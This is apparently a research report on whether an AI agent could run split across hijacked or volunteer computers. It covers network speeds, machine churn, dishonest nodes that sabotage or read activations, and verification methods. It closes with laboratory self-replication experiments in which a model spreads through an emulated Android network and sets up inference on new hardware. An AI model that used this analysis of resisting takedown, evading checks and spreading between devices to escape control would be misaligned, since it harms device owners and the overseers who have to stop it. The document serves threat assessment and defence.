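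Exo returned in December 2025 with a new version that works closely with Apple's hardware. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested it on four Mac Studios lent by Apple, together worth almost $40,000. The Macs used RDMA over Thunderbolt 5 cables, which lets one computer read another's memory directly and cuts the delay between two Macs from 300 microseconds to under 50.

That reduction makes tensor parallelism practical. In the earlier example, the 160 synchronizations per token take 8 seconds over the internet. They take 48 ms at 300 microseconds each, and 8 ms at 50 microseconds each.

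The measured speeds fit this explanation. With Qwen3 235B, llama.cpp dropped from 20.4 tokens a second on one Mac to 15.2 on four, while Exo rose from 19.5 to 31.9, according to AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost*. For a single user to see a gain, the machines must work at the same time, as they do in tensor parallelism, one of Exo's two modes. The cluster also ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight mixture-of-experts model too large for any single Mac, at 28.3 tokens a second.

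How much of this is due to RDMA is less certain. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports 5 tokens a second for Kimi K2 over a standard connection and 25 with RDMA. But llama.cpp, which doesn't support RDMA, reached 18.5 on two of Geerling's Macs. The result of 5 tokens a second is probably due to using tensor parallelism over a slow link, where a pipeline would have been better.

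These clusters are hard to set up and keep running. Every Mac needs a cable to every other Mac, which in practice limited the cluster to four. Somebody has to restart each Mac in recovery mode to switch on RDMA. Geerling was using prerelease software, and when something failed he often had to reboot the whole cluster. *Project Report Bio AI Synergy FDI 2025* (2026) describes a similar cluster of four at UMFT, a Romanian medical university, which was running stably in both modes by February 2026. The UMFT cluster ran models of up to 120 billion weights, which a single well-equipped Mac Studio can hold.

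Exo Labs' combination of a DGX Spark and a Mac Studio, which was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone, also depends on a fast local connection. The Spark does the prefill and sends each layer's key-value cache to the Mac while it works on later layers. According to Willison, the link was 10 Gbit/s Ethernet. The cache for the 8,192 tokens in the test is about 1 GB, which takes 0.8 seconds to send at that speed. Over a 20 Mbit/s uplink it would take almost seven minutes, while the Mac could do the prefill itself in under six seconds.

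### The results side by side

The table lists desk clusters first, then simulated internet connections, then real ones. Where several requests ran at once, the speed for one user is the total speed divided by the number of requests.

| Model | Machines and software | Network | Tokens a second, one user | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion weights | Four Mac Studios, Exo | One desk, Thunderbolt 5 | 28.3 | same |
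| DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion | Four Mac Studios, Exo | One desk, Thunderbolt 5 | 32.5 | same |
| Qwen3 235B | Four Mac Studios, Exo | One desk, Thunderbolt 5 | 31.9 | same |
| Qwen3 235B | Four Mac Studios, llama.cpp | One desk | 15.2 | same |
| gpt-oss-120b | Four AMD computers, llama.cpp | One desk, 5 Gbit/s | 24 | same |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion, about 2 bits | Four AMD computers, llama.cpp | One desk, 5 Gbit/s | 8.3 | same |
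| 8 billion weights | Three Intel PCs, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam | Simulated, 50 ms per hop | 4.8, or 16 with speculative decoding | same |
| Llama 2 70B | Three T4 cards, Petals | Simulated, 100 ms round trip | 1.6 | same |
| BLOOM-176B | Ten RTX 3090 cards, Petals | Simulated, 100 ms round trip | 0.34 | 3.4 for 10 users |
| BLOOM-176B | Fourteen mixed servers, Petals | Internet, two continents | 0.83 | same |
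| LLaMA-30B | Three cards, BloomBee | Internet, US and Canada | 3.4 | 108 for 32 requests |
| LLaMA-30B | Three cards, Petals | Internet, US and Canada | 2.8 | 89 for 32 requests |
| Mistral 7B | Home gaming card and rented A100, Cunningham | Internet, 80 ms round trip | 8.3 | same |
| Qwen3-32B | Seven gaming cards, Parallax | Between data centers, about 10 ms | not reported | about 0.4 requests a second |

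Without speculative decoding, the fastest result for one user over the internet is 8.3 tokens a second, with the smallest model in the table split across only two machines. For models with 70 billion weights or more, no internet result, real or simulated, reaches 2 tokens a second. Most of these results also used texts far shorter than an agent's.

### When splitting is worth it

A single good machine beats most of these clusters. One Mac Studio with 512 GB ran DeepSeek V3.1 at 21.1 tokens a second, so all four Macs together were only 54% faster at more than three times the price. After his first cluster, Geerling advised readers to buy one machine with as much memory as possible before considering a second. That is sound advice for a buyer, but an agent on other people's computers can't follow it because it is limited to the memory those computers already have.

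A gaming PC can run a model such as Qwen3.8-27B on one card, at an estimated 20 to 45 tokens a second on cards with 16 GB. A swarm is slower, so it has to run a clearly better model to be worthwhile. Linking a handful of PCs to run a model of 70 or 120 billion weights probably doesn't meet that test, if it is true that the 27-billion-weight model beats the open models in that range.

The best open models are much larger. One with 753 billion weights takes 377 GB at 4 bits, so it needs at least 18 gaming PCs with 22 GB of graphics memory free on each. Only about one in forty surveyed gaming PCs has a card with that much memory. At 50 ms per hop, network delay alone would take 0.9 seconds per token and 25 hours for the yardstick, or 37 hours if each hop took as long as in the twelve-server Petals test. Speculative decoding might cut these times to a third. Prefill would add more time, and all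 18 PCs would have to stay on throughout.

The same 18 PCs could instead run 18 independent copies of the smaller model, each at least twenty times as fast. Separate copies are better for any job that divides into parts, such as searching many files or trying the same thing on many targets. Splitting one model across the internet makes sense for a single hard problem that the smaller model can't solve and that can wait a day or more.

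Splitting a model is useful more often when the machines are in one building. A company or laboratory with several large unified-memory computers on a fast network could run a trillion-weight model at roughly the speed of a commercial service, and so could anyone who had taken control of those computers. Such sites are rare, and someone usually looks after the machines.

Some devices are so weak that even a small model has to be split across several of them. Fifteen television boxes working together, for example, generated 0.39 tokens a second. One gaming card can do the work of dozens of such boxes, so in a mixed population of hijacked devices, it would be more efficient for the boxes to send their queries to a few strong PCs than to split a model among themselves.

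## Availability records: machines that come and go

A chain of PCs that share one model stops when any owner switches off their PC, because that PC held some of the model's layers and part of the key-value cache.

### Seven machines, 23 interruptions

Suppose each of the seven PCs in the earlier example stays available for four hours on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. Together they lose 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 machines an hour, or one about every 34 minutes. Even if every lost machine is replaced, the group will be interrupted about 23 times in the 13 hours it needs for the yardstick of 100,000 tokens. The chance of no interruptions is e^(−22.75), about one in 7.6 billion.

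A single PC with the same availability pattern does far better. At the speeds estimated for a 16 GB card running Qwen3.8-27B, the yardstick task takes 40 to 90 minutes, and the PC would finish it without interruption 69% to 85% of the time.

Software that starts again from nothing after each interruption has an expected running time of

(e^(departures per hour × hours needed) − 1) ÷ departures per hour

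which for the seven PCs comes to about half a million years. A swarm on home machines therefore needs some way of keeping what it has done.

### How Petals replaces a lost server

Borzunov and colleagues designed Petals for machines that come and go. The client keeps copies of each server's inputs, which are enough to rebuild a lost cache because the cached keys and values depend only on those inputs and the server's weights.

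1. If a server stops answering, the client bans it and works out which layers are missing.
2. The client picks the fastest available server that holds those layers, or several that hold them between them.
3. It sends the stored inputs to the replacement in one batch. The replacement runs its layers over them, which recreates the lost cache.
4. Generation continues from the token where it stopped. The other servers keep their caches and repeat nothing.

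The method assumes that each layer is held by several servers and that the client keeps running. A Petals user's client is their own computer. If an agent runs entirely on scattered machines, the client is one of them, and the stored inputs are lost when that machine disappears.

To test recovery, the researchers split a BLOOM model with 7.1 billion weights across four older gaming cards and reset cards at random. The failure rate is the chance that a given handover to a card fails. The table compares the speed of their method, in tokens per second for a text of 1,024 tokens, with that of two simpler methods. One restarts from scratch after a failure, and the other keeps no cache and rereads the whole text for every token.

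| Failure rate | Roughly one failure per | Restarting | No cache | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 tokens | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 tokens | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1 in 100 | 25 tokens | unfinished after an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

Petals lost 27% of its speed at the middle failure rate and 80% at the highest. With only 128 tokens of text, it lost 7% and 70%. When nothing failed, it was about a third slower than ordinary caching, which the researchers attributed to less mature software.

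Four-hour sessions on seven PCs would cause one failure per 4,400 tokens, a lower rate than any that slowed anything in this test. However, all four cards in the test were in one computer with no bandwidth limit, so resending the inputs took almost no time. The restarting method is also a weak baseline because it regenerates the whole text token by token, when a client could save the text and have the machines prefill it.

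### What each replacement costs on home connections

With the 70-billion-weight model, the client has to resend 16 KB for every token of text so far. The replacement also needs the missing layers. A spare PC may already hold them, while a new one has to download them first. If each place in the chain alternates between sessions and recoveries, then

share of time the chain works = (session ÷ (session + recovery))^machines

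The table applies this to the yardstick, with four-hour sessions, a 20 Mbit/s uplink for the client and a 100 Mbit/s download for the layers. It leaves out the replacement's computing time.

| Text so far | PCs | Time to resend inputs | Job with no interruptions | With spares that hold the layers | With new PCs that download them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 7 | 13 seconds | 13 hours | 13 hours | 16 hours |
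| 21,000 tokens | 7 | 2.3 minutes | 13 hours | 14 hours | 17 hours |
| 68,000 tokens | 10 | 7.4 minutes | 17 hours | 23 hours | 28 hours |

So churn is a minor problem for a chat but a serious one for an agent with a long history. Shorter sessions disrupt long chains most. If sessions averaged one hour, the ten PCs in the last row would work only 16% of the time when replacements had to download their layers. Someone could therefore stop such a swarm without removing all its machines, by making them leave faster than the others can recover.

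Even when nothing fails, the client's copies double each server's upload time for long inputs. The client also has to store about 11 GB of copies for 68,000 tokens and ten PCs.

### Duplicates and backups

Duplicating each stage avoids most of the waiting. If two PCs hold each share of the layers and both keep the cache up to date, the chain stops only when one leaves and the other follows before a replacement is ready. If preparing a replacement takes ten minutes, the seven-stage chain would stop about twice in 13 hours instead of 23 times. But it would need 14 PCs, and each result would have to go to two machines.

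Researchers have recently built similar protection for data centers. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) puts ordinary recovery at up to ten minutes. Its system copies the key-value cache to other machines in the background, so one of them can continue a request almost immediately after a failure. *FailSafe* (2025) also backs up the cache, reloads only the weights it needs, and reports recovery 183 times faster. However, it is built for tensor parallelism, which home connections can't support. *LUMEN* (2026) accounts for how busy the machines are when it makes backups. In a prototype and in simulations, it recovered faster than both restarting and a fixed backup scheme.

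Copying the cache over home connections is slow when the input is long. Each of the seven PCs adds about 47 KB to its cache per token, nearly three times as much as the inputs that Petals stores. Copying takes less than 1 Mbit/s while the agent writes, but backing up a new input of 20,000 tokens would occupy a 20 Mbit/s uplink for more than six minutes.

Data center failures are also easier to deal with. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) examined 18 weeks of production failures and found that in most of them the program crashed while the graphics processor stayed healthy. The weights can then stay in memory until the program restarts. A home PC loses everything in its memory when somebody switches it off. The paper also argues that recovery should aim to restore capacity, not the progress of individual requests. That makes sense for a service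 with thousands of short requests, but an agent's whole job may be a single long request.

*Go With The Flow* (2025) keeps a training run going while machines join, leave or crash. But training is a poor guide to running agents on such machines, because a training step needs no cache from the steps before it.

### How long volunteers' computers stay

The best records come from SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. It ran on BOINC, a program that fetches jobs from a project's server and runs them in the background.

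For *Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*, Javadi, Kondo and colleagues recorded when the processors of about 230,000 computers were free for this work between April 2007 and January 2009. They logged 102 million sessions and 57,800 years of processor time, an average of about five hours per session, so the four hours in the example are realistic for computers of that period.

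Individual computers varied widely around the average. Of those with enough data, 21% came and went at random, and the researchers sorted these into six groups. The last column shows how often a 13-hour job on seven machines from the same group would lose one of them, assuming replacements also came from that group.

| Computers in group | Average session | Average gap | Interruptions in 13 hours |
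|---|---|---|---|
| 23,494 | 4.6 hours | 13.2 hours | 20 |
| 3,348 | 15.6 hours | 11.9 hours | 6 |
| 3,328 | 30.5 hours | 11.9 hours | 3 |
| 3,863 | 51.7 hours | 11.4 hours | 2 |
| 1,516 | 90.2 hours | 17.4 hours | 1 |
| 137 | 132.7 hours | 12.2 hours | 0.7 |

The risk of leaving also changes during a session, although the example assumes it is constant. The curve that the researchers fitted to the largest group implies that a session that has just begun has a 45% chance of lasting an hour, while one that has already lasted ten hours has a 91% chance of lasting another. A chain of machines that have been on since the morning would therefore be much more likely to stay intact than a chain of new arrivals. Neither a computer's location (home, work or school) nor its processor speed predicted its group.

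Over longer periods, the important measure is the share of time that a machine is available. In February 2006, *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* (Anderson and Fedak) found that BOINC was running 81% of the time on SETI@home's 331,785 active computers, and that the owners' settings let it work for 84% of that time, so it could work about 68% of the time overall. Anderson's 2019 paper *BOINC* uses lower figures of about 60% for desktop computers and 40% for mobile devices.

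If each PC is available 60% of the time, a fixed set of seven would all be available at once less than 3% of the time. Assigning seven PCs to each share of the layers, 49 in all, would keep every share covered about 99% of the time. If machines could switch layers instantly, about 20 PCs would be enough, because any seven of them could form a chain. These estimates assume that machines leave independently, which is wrong if many owners switch off at bedtime.

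Borzunov and colleagues simulated a daily cycle with 206 servers, of which 100 to 110 were active at the peak and 15 to 25 at the lowest point. When servers chose their layers at random, most of the time the swarm couldn't form a complete chain. When all servers checked every minute whether to switch layers, the swarm stayed connected throughout and mostly came within 10 to 15% of the best possible output, although each server that switched lost its cache. The simulated cycle was probably harsher than reality, since Javadi and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which only about 6% of SETI@home's computers showed a repeated daily pattern.

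Volunteers also leave for good. Anderson and Fedak found that computers stayed with the project for 91 days on average, not counting those still active. At that rate, a pool of 1,000 would need about 11 new computers a day to stay the same size. Javadi and colleagues put the total computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, at 8.1 petaflops, but that total doesn't show how long any one computer stayed.

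BOINC handles this churn by never making one computer wait for another. It gives each computer a separate job, ideally about an hour long, and has the program save its state every few minutes. If the result hasn't arrived by a deadline, often weeks away, the server sends the job to another computer. Anderson recommends the system for finishing many jobs rather than finishing any one job quickly. Much the same approach could work for agents that each run on one machine, but not for a swarm.

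### How long infections last

Infected devices can disappear even faster. Hajime, a botnet of home routers and other small devices, had about 40,000 members at a time in early 2018. Every 20 minutes, about 2,000 appeared and a similar number vanished. During ten days in March, the median infection lasted 5.6 hours and only 18% lasted more than a day. During ten days in April, after the botnet had spread to another type of router, the median was 6.9 hours and only 24% lasted more than a day.

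A device that restarted and was infected again counted as new, so some of these devices may have come back within minutes. This affects estimates of the botnet's size, but an agent would be lost either way, because a restart wipes the device's memory. Restarts probably don't fully explain the short infections, since infections in the United States, where home routers seldom restart, were generally shorter than those in Brazil or India.

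If Anthropic's fifteen television boxes stayed for the same median of 5.6 hours as Hajime's routers, with a constant risk of leaving, there would be about 130 interruptions in the 69 hours they need for the yardstick. The boxes may well stay longer than the routers did, but even at ten times the median there would be about 13 interruptions.

### Long texts and saved work

*Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026) points out that losing a cache means repeating the prefill but does not make the output wrong. Because an agent works in steps, the program can save the text so far on another machine after each one. After an interruption, only the unfinished step and the prefill have to be repeated. Another gaming PC that already has Qwen3.8-27B would need about three minutes to prefill 68,000 tokens, at the 20 trillion operations a second assumed earlier. If the agent had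 also written a 5,000-token summary, the new machine could start from that in about 14 seconds, though it might miss something the summary left out.

Saved text doesn't include the files an agent changed, so those are lost with the machine unless the agent copied them too. If the machine disappears in the middle of a tool call, the text may not show whether an email was sent or a payment went through. BOINC's jobs avoid this problem because they only calculate and return a file, so running one twice does no harm.

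### From volunteers to hijacked machines

The volunteer records probably overstate how often hijacked PCs would be available. People who join such projects are likely to leave their computers on more than others do. SETI@home also used only about 32 MB of memory, and 72% of users let it run while they were at the computer. A language model that takes most of a graphics card's memory would be much harder to tolerate, even for a volunteer. The records are also 17 to 20 years old, and today's laptops spend much of the day asleep.

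A hijacker could get more running time from a computer than these records show. The records count a computer as unavailable whenever its owner's settings pause the work, and a hijacker can ignore those settings, though this slows the machine while somebody is using it. Ignoring them could recover at most the 16% of running time that SETI@home lost to those pauses.

The 91-day average stay is the figure that applies least well to compromised devices. Volunteers leave when they lose interest or replace a computer, but an infection can also end with a restart, a security update or deliberate removal. Hajime's routers, which many households never switch off, show that a device's hours of operation may be a poor guide to how long an intruder can use it. However, these routers are far too small to run a useful model, so their record can't establish how long an infection would last on a gaming PC.

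## Adversarial tests: machines that cannot be trusted

A machine that sends wrong results can do more damage to a shared model than one that disconnects, because the rest of the chain goes on using what it sends. Suppose that 5% of the available machines are dishonest and a swarm picks seven at random. The chance that all seven are honest is 0.95^7, or 70%, so about 30% of chains contain at least one dishonest machine. In general,

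chance of at least one dishonest machine = 1 − (1 − dishonest share)^machines

Each replacement adds another chance of picking an untrustworthy machine. The seven-PC chain in the earlier example loses about 23 machines during its 13-hour job, so about 30 take part in all.

| Machines that take part | 1% dishonest | 5% dishonest | 20% dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 7 | 7% | 30% | 79% |
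| 18 | 17% | 60% | 98% |
| 30 (seven at a time, with 23 replacements) | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |

These shares are only illustrations, and real swarms don't pick servers at random. Petals gives priority to servers that respond quickly, so a dishonest server with a fast connection would end up in more chains than it would under random selection.

### Stopping or steering the output

Machines in a chain send each other activations, the lists of numbers that a group of layers produces for each token. In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) split three current open models, including Qwen3.8-27B, across five workers and had one worker tamper with its activations. It changed them by less than 1%, in a way that made the model end its answer early.

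On 90 short math, programming and instruction-following problems, honest chains succeeded 71% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of problem. With the dishonest worker, the average success rate fell to 3%, and 92% of answers ended within 30 tokens. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The sabotage worked from every position in the chain, and changes computed on one type of graphics card also worked on two others.

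An agent's program would at least detect an empty answer, and it could try again with a chain of seven other machines. If 5% of machines are dishonest, it would need 1.4 attempts on average to find a chain with no dishonest machines. If 20% are, it would need almost five, and each new chain has to prefill the whole text.

Output that looks normal but is wrong would be more dangerous, because the program carries out whatever tool calls the text contains. Shi's team didn't test this, but they cite a proof by Zamir that changes small enough to pass local checks can in theory steer a model toward any output.

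*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers an attack during fine-tuning. The attacker controls a machine in the middle of the chain training the model, has no access to the plain text, and tries to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that makes the model comply with unsafe requests. Gensyn's summary of the work, *Backdoor in the Middle*, claims that controlling a single stage is enough to affect the whole model. This matters only for a swarm that retrains its model.

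A machine's operator may also cheat to save computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes providers that could run a cheaper model than the customer expects, or return a stored answer without running any model. In a swarm, a server could store its layers in fewer bits than its operator claims. Short tests may not reveal this, since one of the compressed files in Kim's comparison did well in mathematics but much worse on long agent tasks.

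### Reading the text from activations

Someone who has a model's weights can often reconstruct the input text from its activations. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, split Llama-65B among three to five participants. One participant did its share correctly but kept a copy of the activations it received. The researchers used that copy to recover 87% to 93% of the tokens in airline reviews. In the setting where they recovered 88%, the best earlier method recovered 23%.

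Distance from the start of the chain gave little protection. The researchers recovered 93% of tokens after 16 layers and 87% after 64. They recovered names and other key words intact 66% to 77% of the time. Secret fine-tuning didn't help much either. They still recovered 85% of tokens from a 65-billion-weight model without knowing the fine-tuned weights of the earlier layers.

Simple defenses failed. Adding enough random noise to badly damage the output still left about 80% of the tokens recoverable. Rounding the activations to 8 bits, as Petals does, left recovery high, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it sharply but ruined the text. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) instead train the activations to reveal less about the prompt. They report up to 35% less attack success than with existing defenses, but this does not guarantee that prompts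 stay secret.

Cunningham's attack recovered a smaller share of tokens, 59% when the user's computer kept the first two layers private and 35% when it kept the first eight private. But the attack was simple and trained on only about 880 examples, and the results varied by about 10 points between runs. He also assumed that the observer lacked the private layers' weights, which the observer can download if the model is an unmodified open one.

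An observer may be able to infer personal attributes without the exact words of a prompt. Qu's team doubted that this was a practical threat, because a long prompt often mentions several people or places. But Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* that intermediate states alone can expose sensitive attributes, including in court records.

It is less clear how well reconstruction works on an agent's text, which runs to tens of thousands of tokens. But no check of the results can detect an observer who only reads, because reading doesn't change the output.

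### Why honest machines disagree

Honest machines don't all produce exactly the same numbers, which makes their work harder to check. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Different graphics cards and software packages add long lists of numbers in different orders, which changes how the sums are rounded. The usual 16-bit format for activations, bf16, keeps only two or three significant digits, so the differences soon become visible. Shi and colleagues compared two data-center cards, the A100 and the H100, after the first fifth of each model's layers. In 90% of runs, the activations differed by no more than 0.4% to 0.9%, depending on the model. A check has to tolerate differences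 of about this size or it will reject honest machines, and the sabotage in their experiment stayed within that tolerance.

### Repeating the work and voting

One defense is to have several machines do the same work and accept the majority's result. Suppose three PCs hold each share of the layers and 5% of PCs are dishonest. The chance that at least two of the three are dishonest is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

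Over seven shares, the chance of at least one bad majority is 5%. Tripling the chain to 21 PCs therefore cuts the risk from 30% to 5%, the same as running a whole model on one unchecked PC. It also triples the work and raises the chance that a dishonest machine sees the text from 30% to 66%.

Judging the finished answers avoids the rounding problem but requires evaluators. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) warns that dishonest evaluators can distort the scores even when every machine running the model is honest.

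*VeriLLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduces the work needed to check a result by repeating it. A checker that already has the finished text can process all of it in one prefill and compare the activations, without generating anything token by token. The paper puts the checking at about 1% of the original work, provided that most checkers in the whole network are honest.

The saving is smaller for agents, because the formula behind the 1% assumes that the prompt makes up only 1% of the text, and an agent reads far more than it writes. The seven PCs would take almost seven hours to run the average coding session. A second chain on similar connections would need a little over an hour to prefill the text and check it, about 16% of the original time.

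### Fingerprints of activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces the amount of data a checker has to compare. For every 32 new tokens, the machine that runs the model records the 128 largest values in the last layer's activations and packs them into 258 bytes. Rounding affects large values least. The checker repeats the calculation as a prefill and accepts small differences.

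In tests, honest runs with different cards and software disagreed on the rough size of at most 28 of the 128 values. A different model disagreed on at least 125. Even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer changed at least 67, above the limit of 38. The method made no errors in these tests, which included an RTX 4090 gaming card. For a 13-billion-weight model, making the fingerprint took 0.26 ms per token and checking took 81 ms.

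TOPLOC can't detect a provider that writes the text with a small model and then runs the large one over it once to produce the fingerprint. Ong's team also expects it to have difficulty detecting slight fine-tuning and small changes to prompts. It detects 8-bit calculation only by a narrow margin. The checker must also be able to run the model, which is a problem for a swarm in which no single member can hold it.

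Shi and colleagues tried four checks on their sabotaged chains. They gave each check the dishonest worker's location, so it only had to confirm the fault there. Each cell gives the results for Qwen, Muse and Gemma, in that order.

| Check | Honest runs rejected | Sabotaged runs rejected | Dishonest worker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 0, 0, 0% | 48, 0, 100% | 0, 0, 0% |
| Activation-DiFR | 0, 0, 0% | 99, 99, 100% | 0, 0, 0% |
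| TAO | 0, 0, 0% | 96, 48, 100% | 0, 0, 100% |
| SENTINEL | 88, 2, 71% | 96, 2, 68% | 0, 0, 6% |

Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed activations with a trusted run, caught nearly all the sabotage without rejecting honest work. If the client can't identify the culprit, it can still throw the answer away, but it can't exclude the dishonest machine from the next chain. The dishonest machine's small change grows as it passes through honest machines, so the error becomes visible only further along. TAO, which sets tolerances for individual operations, identified the culprit every time with Gemma, but only 30% to 80% of the time when the dishonest worker sat at one of the three middle positions.

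SENTINEL's results are poor partly because it was designed for training, and Shi's team had to adapt it to inference. *SENTINEL* (2026) itself reports F1 scores above 90%, where F1 combines the share of bad stages caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof lets a checker confirm that a machine ran the right calculation without repeating it, but the process is very slow. Ong and colleagues cite zkLLM, which they say takes 986 seconds to produce a proof for a 13-billion-weight model and 803 seconds to check it. By their estimate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days. At that rate, the yardstick of 100,000 tokens would take about three years.

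These figures are second-hand and assume a separate proof for each token. Proving one pass over the finished text might take far less computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a lighter cryptographic check against tampering with weights, activations or prompts. The attacker it considers can still see the model's internal states, so this kind of check doesn't keep the text private.

Homomorphic encryption keeps data private because the machine calculates on encrypted numbers that it can't read. According to Cunningham's comparison of methods, it is 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary inference, so a one-hour job would take between four days and six weeks.

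Trusted hardware is much faster. The processor runs the model in a sealed area and certifies which program is running. The computer's owner can't inspect this area but can still switch the machine off. Cunningham puts the slowdown at two to three times. This approach requires features such as Intel's SGX or TDX, which are mainly found on server chips, so few gaming PCs could use it. Wang and colleagues point out that the sealed areas can leak information through the timing of memory access, and that users have to trust the manufacturer.

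### Who controls a hijacked machine

Most of these defenses assume that the user has at least one trustworthy computer, but an agent that runs entirely on hijacked machines has none. The machine that acts as the client holds the text in plain form, so its owner can read it without reconstructing anything. Owners can also hand a machine to the police or a security company, and a rival criminal who breaks into it gains much the same control.

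Penalties don't deter investigators, because they aren't there for the payment. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted machines, up to 100 times faster than the original work took. The project paid for valid results and penalized invalid ones. Participants couldn't tell which results it would check, so cheating wasn't worth the risk for anyone who wanted the payment.

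Most owners probably never notice an infection and couldn't analyze one, so the share of machines under observation may be well below 5%. With even 1%, investigators would have a 26% chance of taking part in any one 13-hour job on the seven-PC chain, and a 95% chance of taking part in at least one of ten such jobs. If Qu's results hold for longer texts, they could then read most of what the agent reads and writes. Passwords may be harder to recover than ordinary sentences, because the reconstruction method relies partly on which words are likely to come next.

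An investigator could also silence the chain from one machine without finding the others. The operator could then abandon all seven machines and start again. To remove only the investigator's machine, the operator would have to identify it, which the tested checks mostly failed to do.

### The whole model on one machine

The owner of a PC that runs a whole agent can access all of its text, weights and tools. But other owners see nothing of that agent's work, and a dishonest owner can spoil only one copy. If 5% of owners are dishonest, an average of about a third of a copy would be spoiled out of seven run separately. A chain of seven PCs that together run one agent would lose all its output 30% of the time.

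Voting also needs fewer PCs when each one runs the full model. Three such PCs would produce a dishonest majority 0.7% of the time, compared with 5% for the 21 PCs in the tripled chain. Voting among full copies works only for answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, and two honest agents may well fix the same bug with different code.

Qu's experiments suggest that splitting an open model across a chain of machines does little to keep the text secret, even though the machines in the middle don't receive the text itself. Splitting mainly gives more people a chance to read it.

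If weak devices send their queries to a stronger PC, the risk is concentrated there. If a hundred routers depend on one gaming PC, whoever controls it can read all their queries and send them all false answers.

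## Laboratory demonstrations on cheap and compromised devices

Between 2024 and 2026, four research groups asked AI models to make working copies of a model, and some attempts succeeded in each group. None of the experiments involved a small model spreading by itself between real household devices with ordinary security. They tested parts of that scenario separately, so its feasibility depends largely on whether the parts would work together.

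Anthropic's experiments are the most relevant to cheap hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, consider malware that carries a model's weights with it and runs them on the machines it takes over. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* lists the five steps into which they divide its spread:

1. The model finds another machine on the network.
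2. It gains the ability to run programs there.
3. It transfers the weights and the software that runs them.
4. It starts inference on the new machine.
5. The new copy tries to repeat the process.

Zhou and Freeman report that models with up to 30 billion weights can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they have to do them all in sequence.

### Fifteen television boxes

The television-box test used Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights, about 4 billion of which it uses per token. Zhou and Freeman split it across fifteen unbranded Android boxes costing about $55 each, or $825 in total. Each box held a fragment of the model and passed its results to the next, according to Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026).

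Press accounts differ on how much memory the boxes had. Centrum.cz gives 1 to 4 GB, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives 4 GB and calls that a relative luxury among such boxes. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes 13 GB, or almost 0.9 GB per box. A box with 1 GB would have almost no memory left for Android.

At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second, each token took about 2.6 seconds. The boxes were on one local network, where messages arrive almost at once. If they were in fifteen different homes, at 50 ms per hop, each token would take another 0.75 seconds and the speed would drop to about 0.30 tokens a second. Network delay would be a smaller problem here than in the seven-PC example because the boxes themselves are so slow.

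This test measured only whether the hardware could run the model, and how fast. The boxes did not infect one another.

### Setting up inference on unfamiliar machines

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model could get inference running on different kinds of hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, succeeded on eight of nine types. These included a small Nvidia Jetson board, Apple computers and a PC with an RTX 4090, but also data-center hardware such as Xeon servers, a Google TPU and AMD's MI300X, so the result is better evidence that the model can adapt than that it can use cheap devices.

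It was also unreliable at first. Centrum.cz reports that 45% of set-up attempts succeeded without help, and that the rate rose to between 61% and 84% when each copy could read notes left by earlier ones. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives 84% as the rate for the fifth generation. If attempts are independent, going from 45% to 84% cuts the average number of attempts needed for a success from 2.2 to 1.2. The model's weights stayed the same, and a few pages of notes are far easier to pass on than a better model.

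Zhou and Freeman estimate that a set-up on the television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma, based on the boxes' speed and the number of tokens used in the set-up experiments. At 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma would produce roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in that time if it spent all of it generating text. The 100,000-token yardstick is therefore about the minimum Gemma would need to prepare one new host.

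A gaming PC that generates 20 to 45 tokens a second would write the same amount in 40 minutes to three hours. But Anthropic focused on household devices because they tend to be poorly secured, according to The Straits Times.

### Copying a model to the next machine

Only one of Anthropic's experiments involved a model spreading through a network. It used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each emulating an Android 15 device. An agent started on one machine and had to reach the others. Using the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the agent reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

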